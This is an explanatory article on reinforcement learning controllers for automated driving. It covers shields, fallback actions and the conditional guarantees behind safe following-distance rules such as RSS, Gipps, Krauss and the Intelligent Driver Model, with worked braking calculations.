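# Safe fallback actions and safe-distance rules for reinforcement learning controllers in autonomous driving

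## What a fallback is and what it can guarantee

An automated car has to choose its next manoeuvre repeatedly, often several times a second. Engineers can write the rule for that choice by hand or have software learn it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the software tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and learns to choose the actions that scored well. The learned rule is called a policy. A policy can learn useful manoeuvres that no engineer wrote down, but it can also propose unsafe ones, such as a change into an occupied lane.

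Designers therefore pair the policy with a separate checker and a fallback. The checker decides whether a proposed action is safe. The fallback is the action, or the simple controller, that takes over when no proposed action passes. It usually keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. This arrangement helps only if the fallback is itself safe when the car needs it. Researchers can prove that it is, but only under assumptions about brakes, reaction times, sensors and other drivers, and most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions.

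### Reinforcement learning in driving terms

A motorway lane-change agent is a small example that illustrates all the basic terms. Krasowski built it with two colleagues in 2020 and reprints the work in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The "agent" is the learning software, and the "ego vehicle" is the car it controls.

The state is what the agent observes at one moment, here sixteen numbers. Twelve give the distance and relative speed of six surrounding vehicles, the nearest ahead and behind in the ego vehicle's lane and in the lanes on either side, out to 150 m. The other four are the ego vehicle's speed, its acceleration, and its distance along and across the road to a goal area. The actions are changing to the left lane, changing to the right lane and continuing in the current lane. The reward is the score after each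 step: 100 points for reaching the goal, 5 for driving in the goal's lane and a little for every metre of progress. A collision subtracts 100 points, and a gap to another vehicle below the safe one brings a further penalty that grows as the gap shrinks. The policy is a neural network that takes in the sixteen numbers and picks an action. Training adjusts the network to increase its expected total reward.

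The researchers took their traffic data from 5.1 hours of recordings from German motorways. In each scene, they replaced one recorded vehicle with the agent, whose goal was to reach the place where that vehicle had ended up. They trained on 80% of the scenes and tested on the rest.

With the crash penalty but no checker, the agent still caused collisions in 1.3% or 0.8% of the test scenes, depending on the type of network. A later agent for city driving, which Krasowski also reprints, lost 50 points for a collision and still caused one in 1.4% to 7.2% of its test scenes at three German junctions. Agents that train with penalties usually end up safer than they began. But the penalty is only one term in the total reward, so a policy can score higher by accepting more risk to make more progress. Suppose a bold lane change raises the chance of reaching the goal by five percentage points and the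 chance of a crash by one. If reaching the goal earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, the expected reward rises by 4 points, and training favours the lane change.

A heavier penalty would reverse the result of that sum, but it would still affect the policy only through situations the agent met in training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a correctly written reward gives no guarantee for the trained policy, because agents do badly in states unlike those they trained on. Five hours of ordinary motorway traffic may well contain no car that brakes with full force from 30 m/s, and if so, a collision rate of 0.8% is no evidence about that case.

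### Where driving systems use it today

As of 2026, reinforcement learning is mostly used in driving as a second stage of training, and mostly in simulation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model usually learns first to imitate recorded human driving, and developers then refine it with methods that include reinforcement learning. The rewards resemble those of the lane-change agent, with terms for collisions, leaving the road, progress and smoothness. The survey lists limited evaluation on real vehicles as an open problem.

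NVIDIA offers developers open software for this second stage, in which a model learns from the consequences of its own braking and steering in a simulator. It has also released a 34-billion-parameter driving model trained this way. When NVIDIA ran that model through 913 reconstructed scenes, it found collisions and close encounters that comparison with recorded driving had not revealed.

Some research groups go further and train driving policies without human examples. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, then trained a camera-only planner to copy it. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy entirely on synthetic data by self-play, where copies of the policy drive among one another.

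Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, supplements training with a separate onboard layer that verifies the learned driving model's trajectories, as described in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop" against plans that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer itself uses AI, including reinforcement learning, whereas the checkers in most of the academic work below compute their results from explicit bounds on how vehicles can move. As with a learned policy, it is uncertain how a learned checker will behave in untested situations.

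### One decision cycle

At each decision the policy proposes an action, and the checker verifies it before the car carries it out. In the lane-change agent, a conventional planner turns the action into candidate trajectories the car could physically drive, up to 2.7 seconds long, and adds a full-braking manoeuvre to the end. Separate software then uses set-based prediction, which computes every place the surrounding vehicles could reach in that time, given physical limits and basic traffic rules, rather than only their likeliest paths. The action passes if the car's planned position never overlaps with any of those places and the plan ends in a state from which the car can stay safe. If nothing passes, the car carries out the fallback.

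The checker can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the checker a shield and describes both arrangements. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, which is the arrangement the lane-change agent uses. A shield placed after the agent corrects unsafe choices. The placement affects how the agent learns, but in both designs only verified actions reach the controls. Alshiekh and colleagues also ask for minimum interference, meaning that the shield should forbid an action only if it could endanger safety.

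In practice a checker forbids somewhat more than that. Krasowski and colleagues write the checker as a function of state and action that returns 1 if the pair is verified safe and 0 otherwise. If its model of the world holds, the function never returns 1 for a dangerous action, but it may return 0 for a harmless one because the calculation was cautious or not detailed enough.

A checker also has to look well past the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before anything abnormal happens. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. The city-driving agent makes a choice every 0.4 seconds, and the car covers 12 m in that time. A checker that looked only one interval ahead would keep approving full speed until the car was 12 m from the edge, 63 m past the point where it had to start braking.

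The fallback must be computed before an emergency occurs. The city-driving agent attaches a fail-safe trajectory to every action it approves. If it finds no safe action in a later cycle, the car follows the verified trajectory attached to the last approved action. The checker rejects any action that would leave the car without a verified fail-safe trajectory, so the car always has one. A state from which such a trajectory keeps the car safe for all later time is called an invariably safe state. The safety proof works by induction over cycles and relies on the car never leaving these states.

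The lane-change agent caused no collisions in training or testing with the checker and fallback, but it reached its goal in only 87.5% or 75.4% of test scenes, compared with 95.0% or 97.1% without them.

### Three default actions

"Stay in the lane" can mean holding speed, following at a safe distance, or braking to a stop, and these differences matter a good deal for safety.

In a reference case, the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle, the one directly ahead in its lane, both drive at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle needs 0.5 s to respond, may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at at least 6 m/s². The lead vehicle can brake at up to 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 39.1 m, according to the formula that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS),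 the safety model of driver-assistance company Mobileye.

Suppose the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can when the gap is exactly 39.1 m. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it hits the lead vehicle after about 3.1 seconds, with a speed difference of about 25 m/s. Holding speed, the natural reading of "do nothing", is therefore not a safe fallback when the vehicle ahead slows down. If the ego vehicle follows the safe-distance rule, it brakes after its response time and stops just behind the lead vehicle, even in the worst case the assumptions allow. If the lead vehicle brakes gently, the rule lets the ego vehicle slow gently too.

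Braking to a stop is the crudest of the three fallbacks. A car travelling at 30 m/s and decelerating at 6 m/s² stops in 5 seconds, and is then stationary in a lane where others are driving fast. The danger then comes from the vehicle directly behind, called the rear follower.

The lane-change agent contains a version of each. "Continuing in the current lane" is an ordinary action: the planner picks the speed, and the checker must approve the result like any other proposal. The fallback is a separate, verified adaptive cruise control that keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance. The researchers chose it because its safety has no time limit, whereas a planned trajectory runs out after a few seconds. The planner appends the braking manoeuvre only so that the checker can confirm that stopping would still be possible, and the car never drives it. In the city-driving agent, braking is the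 actual fallback. The car brakes fully to a standstill or, if it is already on the junction, accelerates to clear it and then stops.

### Why the guarantee is conditional

None of these defaults is safe against everything other drivers might do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and they use a picture to show that no such action exists. In the picture, a car on a multi-lane road has other cars on every side. If it brakes, the car behind may hit it. Accelerating brings it closer to the car in front, and steering takes it into a car beside it. If it carries on as before, any of the surrounding cars can still swerve into it. A rule against getting into this position would amount, in the paper's words, to "staying in the parking lot", because a car can't avoid it on a busy motorway.

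Human drivers face the same problem and manage it by assuming that others will behave within reason. RSS draws on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to use reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and defines "reasonable" with numbers such as the hardest braking to expect from a car in front. This gives a conditional guarantee, a proof that the ego vehicle causes no collision as long as the stated assumptions hold. On a single lane, a car that responds as RSS requires will not hit the car in front, provided that car does not brake harder than the assumed maximum or drive backwards. If the car in front does brake harder, the proof no longer applies and there may be a crash. Assuming unlimited braking would cover this case, but the ego vehicle would then have to treat every moving car ahead as if it stood still, and normal traffic could not flow.

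A vehicle that is guaranteed not to cause a collision can still be involved in one. Krasowski and colleagues note that in practice researchers often settle for legal or passive safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by other road users against the system. The lane-change agent's zero collisions were counted this way. The researchers excluded crashes such as another vehicle hitting the ego vehicle from behind, partly because recorded cars replay their old paths and cannot react to the ego vehicle. This is a fair way to test the proof but a poor measure of passenger safety, since passengers get hurt whoever is at fault. RSS also requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another, even if it would not be at fault.

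### Hard, probabilistic and soft claims

The word "safe" covers claims of very different strength in papers on reinforcement learning. Krasowski illustrates these claims with a single task, in which a vehicle must reach a goal while an obstacle crosses its path.

A soft claim means that safety is part of the training objective, through a term such as a crash penalty. In the illustration, the vehicle takes the quick route and clips the obstacle. Soft methods are popular because they need no model of the car or the traffic, and they suit tasks where a failure does little damage. The agent can crash while it learns, and there is no guarantee that it won't crash after training.

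A probabilistic claim bounds the chance of failure. One such design blocks an action if its estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In the illustration, the vehicle passes with a margin that covers the obstacle's likely positions, but not all possible ones. A probabilistic claim is the natural choice when disturbances have no fixed upper limit or when engineers must estimate the model from data. How strict the bound is depends on what the probability refers to. A car that decides every 0.4 seconds makes 9,000 decisions an hour, so a bound of 0.1% per decision would permit nine failures an hour on average.

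A hard claim allows no exceptions within its model, in training or in use. For example, the vehicle slows down to let an obstacle pass, even though it then arrives later. The proof needs a conformant model, which is one whose predictions include all safety-relevant behavior of the real car and traffic. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that provably safe methods do not apply without such a model. Even a hard claim therefore depends on its model's assumptions. The RSS guarantee for a single lane is a hard claim, but it no longer holds if the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s² when the model assumed at most 8.

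## How to compute a safe following distance

The safe following distance depends on where the two vehicles would stop if the lead vehicle braked as hard as it could and the ego vehicle started braking a little later, perhaps less hard. The gap is large enough if the ego vehicle would stop short of the lead vehicle's rear bumper without hitting it on the way.

### From two stopping distances to the RSS formula

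A car that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration b stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). From 30 m/s, the car stops in 56.25 m at 8 m/s² and in 75 m at 6 m/s².

The ego vehicle also covers ground before it brakes. Its sensors have to register that the lead vehicle is slowing, the software has to react, and the brakes have to engage. The response time ρ covers all of this. At a steady speed v_r, the ego vehicle travels v_r·ρ in that time and then needs v_r²/(2·b_r) to stop, where b_r is the braking it is sure to achieve. The lead vehicle, at speed v_f, travels at least v_f²/(2·b_f) before it stops, where b_f is the hardest braking it might use. The gap has to make up the difference:

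d = v_r·ρ + v_r²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

RSS adds one complication. The ego vehicle might be accelerating at the moment the lead vehicle brakes, for instance because the policy has just decided to close a gap. If it accelerates at a throughout the response time, it travels an extra ½·a·ρ² and begins braking from the higher speed v_r + a·ρ. The formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is therefore:

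d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f))

The distance runs from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the lead vehicle's rear bumper. The formula includes max(0, …) because the sum inside can be negative when the lead vehicle is much faster. For example, if the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and the lead vehicle at 30 m/s, the sum is about −9 m with the reference values for response and braking. The ego vehicle would stop about 9 m behind the lead vehicle even if their bumpers almost touched at the start, so the formula returns zero.

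Researchers interpret b_r in two ways, which give quite different safe distances. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (discussed below) take it as the least braking the ego vehicle can produce. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, takes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, and cites example values of 4 m/s² for b_r, 8 m/s² for b_f, 0.3 s for the response time and 2 m/s² for the acceleration. With both cars at 30 m/s, these values give a safe distance of 69.9 m. Under Hasuo's interpretation, the car never has to brake sharply to stay safe, but it must keep a much longer following distance.

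### The reference case, term by term

The reference case has v_r = v_f = 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s².

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 30 × 0.5 | 15.00 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Ego vehicle's braking distance from 31 m/s | 31² / (2 × 6) | 80.08 m |
| Lead vehicle's braking distance from 30 m/s | 30² / (2 × 8) | −56.25 m |
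| Safe distance | | 39.08 m |

At 30 m/s, a distance of 39.1 m is a time gap of 1.3 s. The difference in braking contributes the most, because the ego vehicle needs 18.75 m more than the lead vehicle to stop from 30 m/s. The response time adds 15 m. The allowance for acceleration adds 5.3 m, nearly all of it because the ego vehicle starts braking at 31 m/s instead of 30.

The time gap increases with speed because braking distances grow with the square of speed. With the same values and both vehicles at equal speed, the safe distance is 9.1 m at 10 m/s (a time gap of 0.9 s) and 60.3 m at 40 m/s (1.5 s). A slower lead vehicle has a larger effect. For an ego vehicle at 30 m/s, the safe distance is 70.3 m behind a vehicle driving at 20 m/s and 95.3 m behind a stationary one.

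### Why it is enough to check the start and the end

The formula compares only the cars' final positions. To show that the cars don't collide earlier, the RSS proof uses the worst case the assumptions allow, in which the lead vehicle brakes at b_f from the start, while the ego vehicle accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_r. If the lead vehicle braked more gently, or the ego vehicle braked harder, the cars would be further apart at every moment.

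The proof also assumes that b_r is smaller than b_f, so until the lead vehicle stops, it slows down faster than the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle is slower at first, the gap grows until the two speeds are equal. From then on the ego vehicle is faster, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start, when the cars are already apart, or at the end, which the formula covers. Hasuo sets this out in four cases and calls the assumption about b_r and b_f "crucial".

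*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, shows that if the cars start even slightly closer than the RSS distance, the worst case ends in a collision. The ego vehicle must therefore respond when the gap falls below this distance, and a planner would normally aim for a somewhat larger gap. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates the test scenarios of an international standard into logical formulas, also uses the RSS distance as a limit, and counts a situation as dangerous once the gap has stayed below it for a set minimum time.

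The formula can make the distance too short because it lets the ego vehicle's deceleration jump to b_r at the end of the response time, whereas real brakes take a moment to build up force. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, extend the definition to any braking profile, meaning any curve of speed over time that ends in a stop, and work out one in which deceleration builds up at a limited rate. They designed this profile for driver assistance, where early and gentle braking is less of a shock to the driver and to the driver behind. If deceleration in the reference case grows by 10 m/s² each second after the response time, it takes 0.6 s to reach 6 m/s². The ego vehicle's braking distance from 31 m/s then grows from 80.1 m to 89.3 m, and the safe distance grows to 48.3 m. A designer who keeps the simpler formula has to allow for this delay in ρ.

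### Time-gap rules

Engineers have several older rules to choose from. The simplest is the two-second rule, which sets the distance at 2 s × v_r, or 60 m at 30 m/s. Its general form is the constant time gap:

d = d_0 + T·v_r

Here T is the chosen time gap and d_0 is the clearance the car keeps at a standstill. The rule is meant to give a steady, predictable gap that a driver or a cruise control can hold without any information about the brakes.

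*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), an Intel-supported validation of RSS, reports that driver-assistance systems typically use fixed rules of this kind, and that these rules can be either too cautious or too optimistic. With the reference values, the two-second rule is too cautious when both vehicles are driving at 30 m/s, where it leaves 21 m more than necessary. But the rule uses only the ego vehicle's speed, so at 30 m/s it still gives 60 m when the lead vehicle is driving at 20 m/s and 70.3 m is needed. At that ego speed, the gap is too short whenever the lead vehicle is slower than about 24 m/s.

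A controller can also apply the rule continuously, by setting the car's speed to keep the time gap at T. Traffic researchers call this Newell's simplified model. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, proves that a car following this model never collides, but only if it can brake without limit. With a time gap of 1.6 s, the car keeps driving at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle until it has 48 m of clearance left, and then brakes at up to 18.75 m/s². Jin then capped the braking at 2 m/s². At that rate the car needs 225 m to stop from 30 m/s, so it hits the stopped vehicle. Stopping within 48 m takes a constant deceleration of v/(2T), here 9.4 m/s², even with no delay. A constant time gap works among cars that move at similar speeds, but it can't be used to decide when a car should start slowing for a queue.

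Automatic emergency braking relies on the time to collision, which is how long the cars have before they collide if neither changes speed. It equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why it cannot replace a safe distance. If a car travels at 10 m/s, 3 cm behind another car travelling at 9.99 m/s, the time to collision is 3 s, so a system that intervenes at 2 s does nothing. At equal speeds, the time to collision is infinite, however small the gap.

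### Gipps and Krauss

Two models from traffic simulation come much closer to RSS. Gipps published the first in 1981, on the principle that drivers go as fast as they can while still being able to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. He compared the same two stopping distances but solved for speed instead of distance. Lücken (2019), in *Resolving Collisions for the Gipps Car-Following Model*, restates the result. Let g be the current gap minus the clearance the driver wants at a standstill, and let τ be the interval between speed updates. With the safety margin Gipps mostly used, an extra delay of τ/2, the highest safe speed at the next update is:

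v_safe = −b_r·τ + √(b_r²·τ² + b_r·(2·g − v_r·τ + v_f²/b_f))

The simulated driver drives at the lower of this speed and the speed it would reach by accelerating normally on a free road (*Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai*, 2018).

When both cars hold the same speed v, the formula implies a gap of 1.5·τ·v + v²/(2·b_r) − v²/(2·b_f). This is the RSS distance without the allowance for acceleration, with 1.5·τ in place of the response time. With a total delay of 0.5 s and the reference braking values, the gap at 30 m/s is 33.75 m. At that gap, the speed formula returns 30 m/s, so the car holds its speed. At a gap of 30 m, it returns 29.3 m/s, and the car begins to slow.

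Gipps designed his model to simulate realistic traffic, and simulators such as AIMSUN still use it. A checker also needs the formula to work just after another vehicle cuts in, when the gap may well be shorter than the standstill clearance and the lead vehicle slow. Jin points out that, in a simplified version of the model, the quantity under the square root can become negative in these conditions, which leaves the formula with no real solution.

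The Krauss model starts from the same comparison but assumes that every car brakes equally hard, at b. *Breakdown and recovery in traffic flow models* states its safety condition: the follower's reaction distance plus its braking distance must not exceed the gap plus the leader's braking distance. Replacing the average of the leader's speed and the follower's new speed by the average of their present speeds removes the square root, and leaves a formula that is quick to compute:

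v_safe = v_f + (g − v_f·τ) / ((v_r + v_f)/(2·b) + τ)

Here τ is the driver's reaction time. According to *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), simulators widely adopted the model because it is efficient and robust. *Learning to Simulate on Sparse Trajectory Data* (2021) names it as the default in SUMO and CityFlow. A driving policy trained in either simulator with default settings therefore trains among cars that follow this rule.

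When both vehicles travel at the same speed v, the Krauss formula keeps the car's speed unchanged if the gap g equals v·τ, where τ is the reaction time. In steady traffic, the formula therefore gives a constant time gap of one reaction time, and *On Constant Distance Spacing Policies for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) uses it directly for that purpose. Unlike the plain time-gap rule, the formula also slows the car early enough when the vehicle ahead is slower.

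Cars in the Krauss model provably do not crash if several conditions hold. *Probabilistic Traffic Flow Breakdown In Stochastic Car Following Models* lists the main ones: the lead vehicle never brakes harder than b, the follower can also brake at b, and the simulation's time step is no longer than the reaction time. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016) adds that the time gap must be at least one time step. The proof covers only the version without random variation. The full model randomly slows cars a little to imitate imperfect driving, and this slowdown added to hard braking could exceed b.

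Even a collision-free rule can produce a collision behind a stopped vehicle if the program moves the car at its old speed, which is the common method. Jin instead computes the new speed first and then moves the car at that speed.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model to reproduce the traffic jams they saw in data from German motorways. They objected that the Gipps and Krauss models avoid accidents but, without random variation, show none of the instabilities through which real traffic breaks down. This is a serious defect when modelling traffic jams, but it doesn't matter when the models are used as safety rules.

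The Intelligent Driver Model computes an acceleration directly:

acceleration = a·[1 − (v_r/v_0)⁴ − (s_des/s)²]

s_des = s_0 + v_r·T + v_r·(v_r − v_f)/(2·√(a·b))

The first part accelerates the car towards its desired speed v_0. The second slows it when the actual gap s is small compared with the desired gap s_des, which grows with speed and with the rate of approach. The standard values are 0.73 m/s² for a, an ordinary acceleration, 1.67 m/s² for b, a comfortable deceleration, and 2 m for s_0, the gap at a standstill. The standard v_0 is 120 km/h, and T is 1.6 s, slightly less than the 1.8 s that German authorities recommend. The result is smooth driving, and at a steady 30 m/s a car with these values settles 85 m behind the vehicle ahead.

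Treiber and colleagues describe the model as accident-free because of how it brakes in an emergency. If a car needs a deceleration of b_k to stop before a standing obstacle, it brakes at roughly b_k²/b, where b is the comfortable deceleration. The car therefore brakes less than it needs to when b_k is below b, making up the difference later, and harder than it needs to when b_k is above b, which brings the situation back under control. But the formula doesn't limit how hard the car brakes. If a standing obstacle appears 75 m ahead of a car at 30 m/s, the car needs 6 m/s² to stop in time, but the formula gives more than 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach. The formula also leaves out response time, so it doesn't give a distance from which a car with real brakes is sure to stop.

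Jin found two further problems when he repeated one of the original simulations, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle. The car began slowing more than 1,000 m away, although a driver with a one-second reaction time and comfortable braking would need 366 m. Slowing that early would surprise other drivers on a real road. In the last moments, the car's speed also dropped below zero, so it rolled backwards before settling. A designer can correct this by forbidding negative speeds.

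The rules give quite different gaps when the two vehicles' speeds differ. The next table shows the gap below which each rule makes the ego vehicle slow down. RSS, Gipps and Krauss use a delay of 0.5 s and ego braking of 6 m/s². RSS and Gipps assume that the lead vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s², while Krauss assumes 6 m/s². The Intelligent Driver Model uses its standard parameter values.

| Rule | Both at 20 m/s | Both at 30 m/s | Ego at 30, lead at 20 m/s | Does it exclude a collision? |
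|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 22.0 m | 39.1 m | 70.3 m | Yes, within its braking and response limits |
| Two-second rule | 40 m | 60 m | 60 m | No |
| Gipps | 18.3 m | 33.8 m | 65.0 m | Yes, within its limits, if the follower brakes no harder than the leader |
| Krauss | 10.0 m | 15.0 m | 56.7 m | Yes, if the leader brakes no harder than the follower |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 36.4 m | 85.3 m | 317 m | Only with unlimited braking |

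A longer gap isn't necessarily backed by a stronger safety proof. Krauss has the shortest gaps here and a proof, while the Intelligent Driver Model has mostly the longest gaps and no proof that holds for real brakes. *SEIDM* (2026), a comparison of following models for automated cars, judges Krauss by gap length alone. It concludes that Krauss violates realistic safety margins because the Krauss cars settled 44 m apart, against 84 m for the paper's own variant of the Intelligent Driver Model. The reported traffic flow implies a speed of about 26 m/s, at which the reference values require only about 32 m. Whether 44 m is too short depends on how hard each car can brake.

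### What equal braking assumes

If both cars brake equally hard, the safe distance shrinks dramatically. For the lane-change agent's penalty on short gaps, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, calculate the safe distance with one braking value b for both cars:

d = v_r·t + (v_r² − v_f²)/(2·b)

The calculation uses a reaction time t of 0.32 s and a deceleration b of 11.5 m/s², based on mid-size cars such as the BMW 320i. When both cars travel at the same speed, their braking distances cancel and only the reaction distance remains, which is 9.6 m at 30 m/s. The result then doesn't depend on b, so the formula would also give 9.6 m if both cars could brake at only 3 m/s².

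The braking distances cancel only if both vehicles brake equally hard. If the lead vehicle brakes at 11.5 m/s² and the ego vehicle can only brake at 10.5 m/s², the ego vehicle needs another 3.7 m. With the reference braking values of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the lead vehicle, and the same reaction time, the safe distance is 9.6 + 75 − 56.25, or 28.4 m, about three times the 9.6 m needed with equal braking. If the ego vehicle followed at 9.6 m with these braking values, it would hit the lead vehicle 2.3 s after the lead vehicle starts braking, while still moving 6.6 m/s faster.

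This does not by itself undermine the lane-change agent's safety proof, because the checker relies on set-based prediction, while the formula is used to score the agent and measure how often it drives too close. But using the 9.6 m from the reward as the limit in a checker would be a mistake. The choice of braking values, covered in the next section, matters more here than the choice between formulas.

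### When the follower has the better brakes

The RSS proof assumes that the ego vehicle brakes less hard than the lead vehicle. If a designer sets the ego vehicle's braking rate b_r higher than the lead vehicle's b_f, the formula can give a following distance that is too short to prevent a crash. Koopman and colleagues found this problem by modelling the braking process over time. A follower with strong brakes can hit the lead vehicle before stopping, even if its calculated stopping point is well behind the lead vehicle's.

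Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the response time is 1 s and the ego vehicle does not accelerate during it. The ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s², while the lead vehicle, perhaps a heavily loaded lorry, can brake at no more than 5 m/s². The ego vehicle travels 30 m during the response time and 56.25 m while braking, a total of 86.25 m. The lead vehicle travels 90 m while braking. The difference is −3.75 m, so the original formula returns 0 m, and any gap would count as safe.

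During the first second, however, only the lead vehicle brakes. It slows to 25 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 2.5 m. The ego vehicle then starts braking while it is 5 m/s faster. Its deceleration is 3 m/s² greater than the lead vehicle's, so the speeds become equal after another 1.67 s, during which the gap shrinks by 4.2 m. Both vehicles are then moving at 16.7 m/s, and the gap begins to grow. The ego vehicle therefore needs an initial gap of 6.7 m to avoid a collision. With a gap of 3 m, it would hit the lead vehicle 1.1 s after the lead vehicle began braking.

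The general calculation has the same two steps. First find the closing speed at the end of the response time, which is Δv = v_r − v_f + (a + b_f)·ρ. The distance is then:

d = (v_r − v_f)·ρ + ½·(a + b_f)·ρ² + Δv²/(2·(b_r − b_f))

Koopman and colleagues use the larger of this value and the original RSS distance whenever the ego vehicle has the better brakes and is the faster car at the end of the response time. Their rule is safe but sometimes too cautious, because the new expression is exact only if the two speeds become equal before the lead vehicle stops. If the ego vehicle brakes at 5.5 m/s² instead of 8, the lead vehicle stops first, and the gap is smallest when the ego vehicle stops. The original formula then correctly gives 21.8 m, while the rule gives 27.5 m.

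Lücken showed in the same year that the Gipps model has the same flaw. Gipps proved only that a car that satisfies the safety condition will keep satisfying it, and the condition compares only the cars' final positions. In Lücken's simulation, two cars drive at 10 m/s, and the leader brakes at 1.5 m/s². Because the follower can brake harder, at 4.5 m/s², the formula lets it keep its speed for too long, and the cars collide.

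Lücken gives two remedies. One is an exact formula that checks the gap throughout the manoeuvre. The other keeps the old formula but sets the leader's braking value at least as high as the follower's. This is simpler but requires a larger gap. In the lorry example, assuming 8 m/s² for both vehicles makes the required gap 30 m instead of 6.7 m.

The reference case needs neither remedy, because its b_r of 6 m/s² is below its b_f of 8 m/s². The result also holds if the ego vehicle brakes harder than 6 m/s², because this leaves it further back at every moment. The problem arises when a checker assigns different braking limits to different kinds of vehicle, such as a low limit to lorries so that the car can follow them more closely. Such a checker has to use the exact calculation for every vehicle whose assumed braking is weaker than the ego vehicle's own.

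## Choosing values for braking, reaction time and road grip

Apart from the two speeds, the safe-distance formula uses the ego vehicle's response time ρ, acceleration a and assured braking b_r, and the lead vehicle's hardest braking b_f. A designer can test the first three on the ego vehicle, but b_f depends on which vehicle is in front.

Overly cautious values make the car keep a longer gap than it needs, but the harm grows quickly when the values are too optimistic. If the gap is x metres too short, a car braking at b hits the stopped vehicle ahead at a speed of √(2·b·x). With braking at 6 m/s², a gap that is 1 metre too short leads to an impact at 3.5 m/s, and one that is 10 metres too short leads to an impact at 11 m/s, or 39 km/h.

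### Response time and acceleration

Engineers can measure the response time by braking a lead vehicle on a test track and recording how long the ego vehicle takes to reach its assured braking. The safe-distance formula must use the longest response time that can occur, so an average over many runs is too short. In the reference case, every extra 0.1 s adds about 4 m to the safe distance, and a response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s raises it from 39.1 m to 60.1 m. If the designer assumes 0.5 s but the ego vehicle takes 1 s, then at a following distance of 39.1 m it hits the braking lead vehicle after 3.7 s, while driving 15 m/s faster than the lead vehicle.

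The acceleration is the easiest value to control, because the software can prevent the policy from accelerating when the gap is close to the limit. The safe distance falls to 33.8 m with no acceleration and rises to 44.6 m with 4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². Limiting the motor doesn't quite guarantee zero acceleration, though, because gravity can accelerate a coasting car at almost 0.5 m/s² on a 5% downhill gradient.

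### The ego vehicle's own braking

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* defines b_r in a third way, as the minimum reasonable braking that a human driver is likely to use. The two interpretations described earlier were the least braking the car can produce and the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Mobileye's definition helps decide who caused a crash between human drivers, but a checker in an automated car needs the braking that the fallback will command and the car will deliver. If the fallback limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort while the checker uses 6 m/s², the proof fails even with perfect brakes.

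The safe distance is very sensitive to the following car's braking. With the other reference values unchanged, it is 27.6 m for braking of 7 m/s², 39.1 m for 6, 55.1 m for 5 and 79.1 m for 4. A car that keeps 39.1 m but brakes at only 5 m/s² hits the stopped lead vehicle at 12.7 m/s (46 km/h).

A brake test on a dry track with new tyres measures the car's best braking, but b_r has to be a deceleration the car can still reach in poor conditions. Koopman and colleagues list causes of weaker braking that can appear within one trip, such as overheated brakes, cold tyres, or water on the brakes after a puddle. Others develop over months, including worn brakes, shallow tread and a damaged brake actuator. They suggest that the car could brake occasionally to check that nothing has changed, but add that engineers still have to work out how much self-testing is worthwhile. Gentle test braking also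 cannot confirm that the car could brake hard, because slowing at 1 m/s² without trouble does not show that the road has enough grip for 6 m/s².

### The lead vehicle's braking, and who should set it

The ego vehicle can't know how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, so it has to assume a maximum value, b_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of b_f as a trade-off between soundness, meaning that the assumption covers what really happens, and usefulness. Raising b_f from 8 to 10 m/s² in the reference case increases the safe distance from 39.1 m to 50.3 m. Assuming unlimited braking increases it to 95.3 m, the same distance as behind a stationary vehicle and too long for normal traffic.

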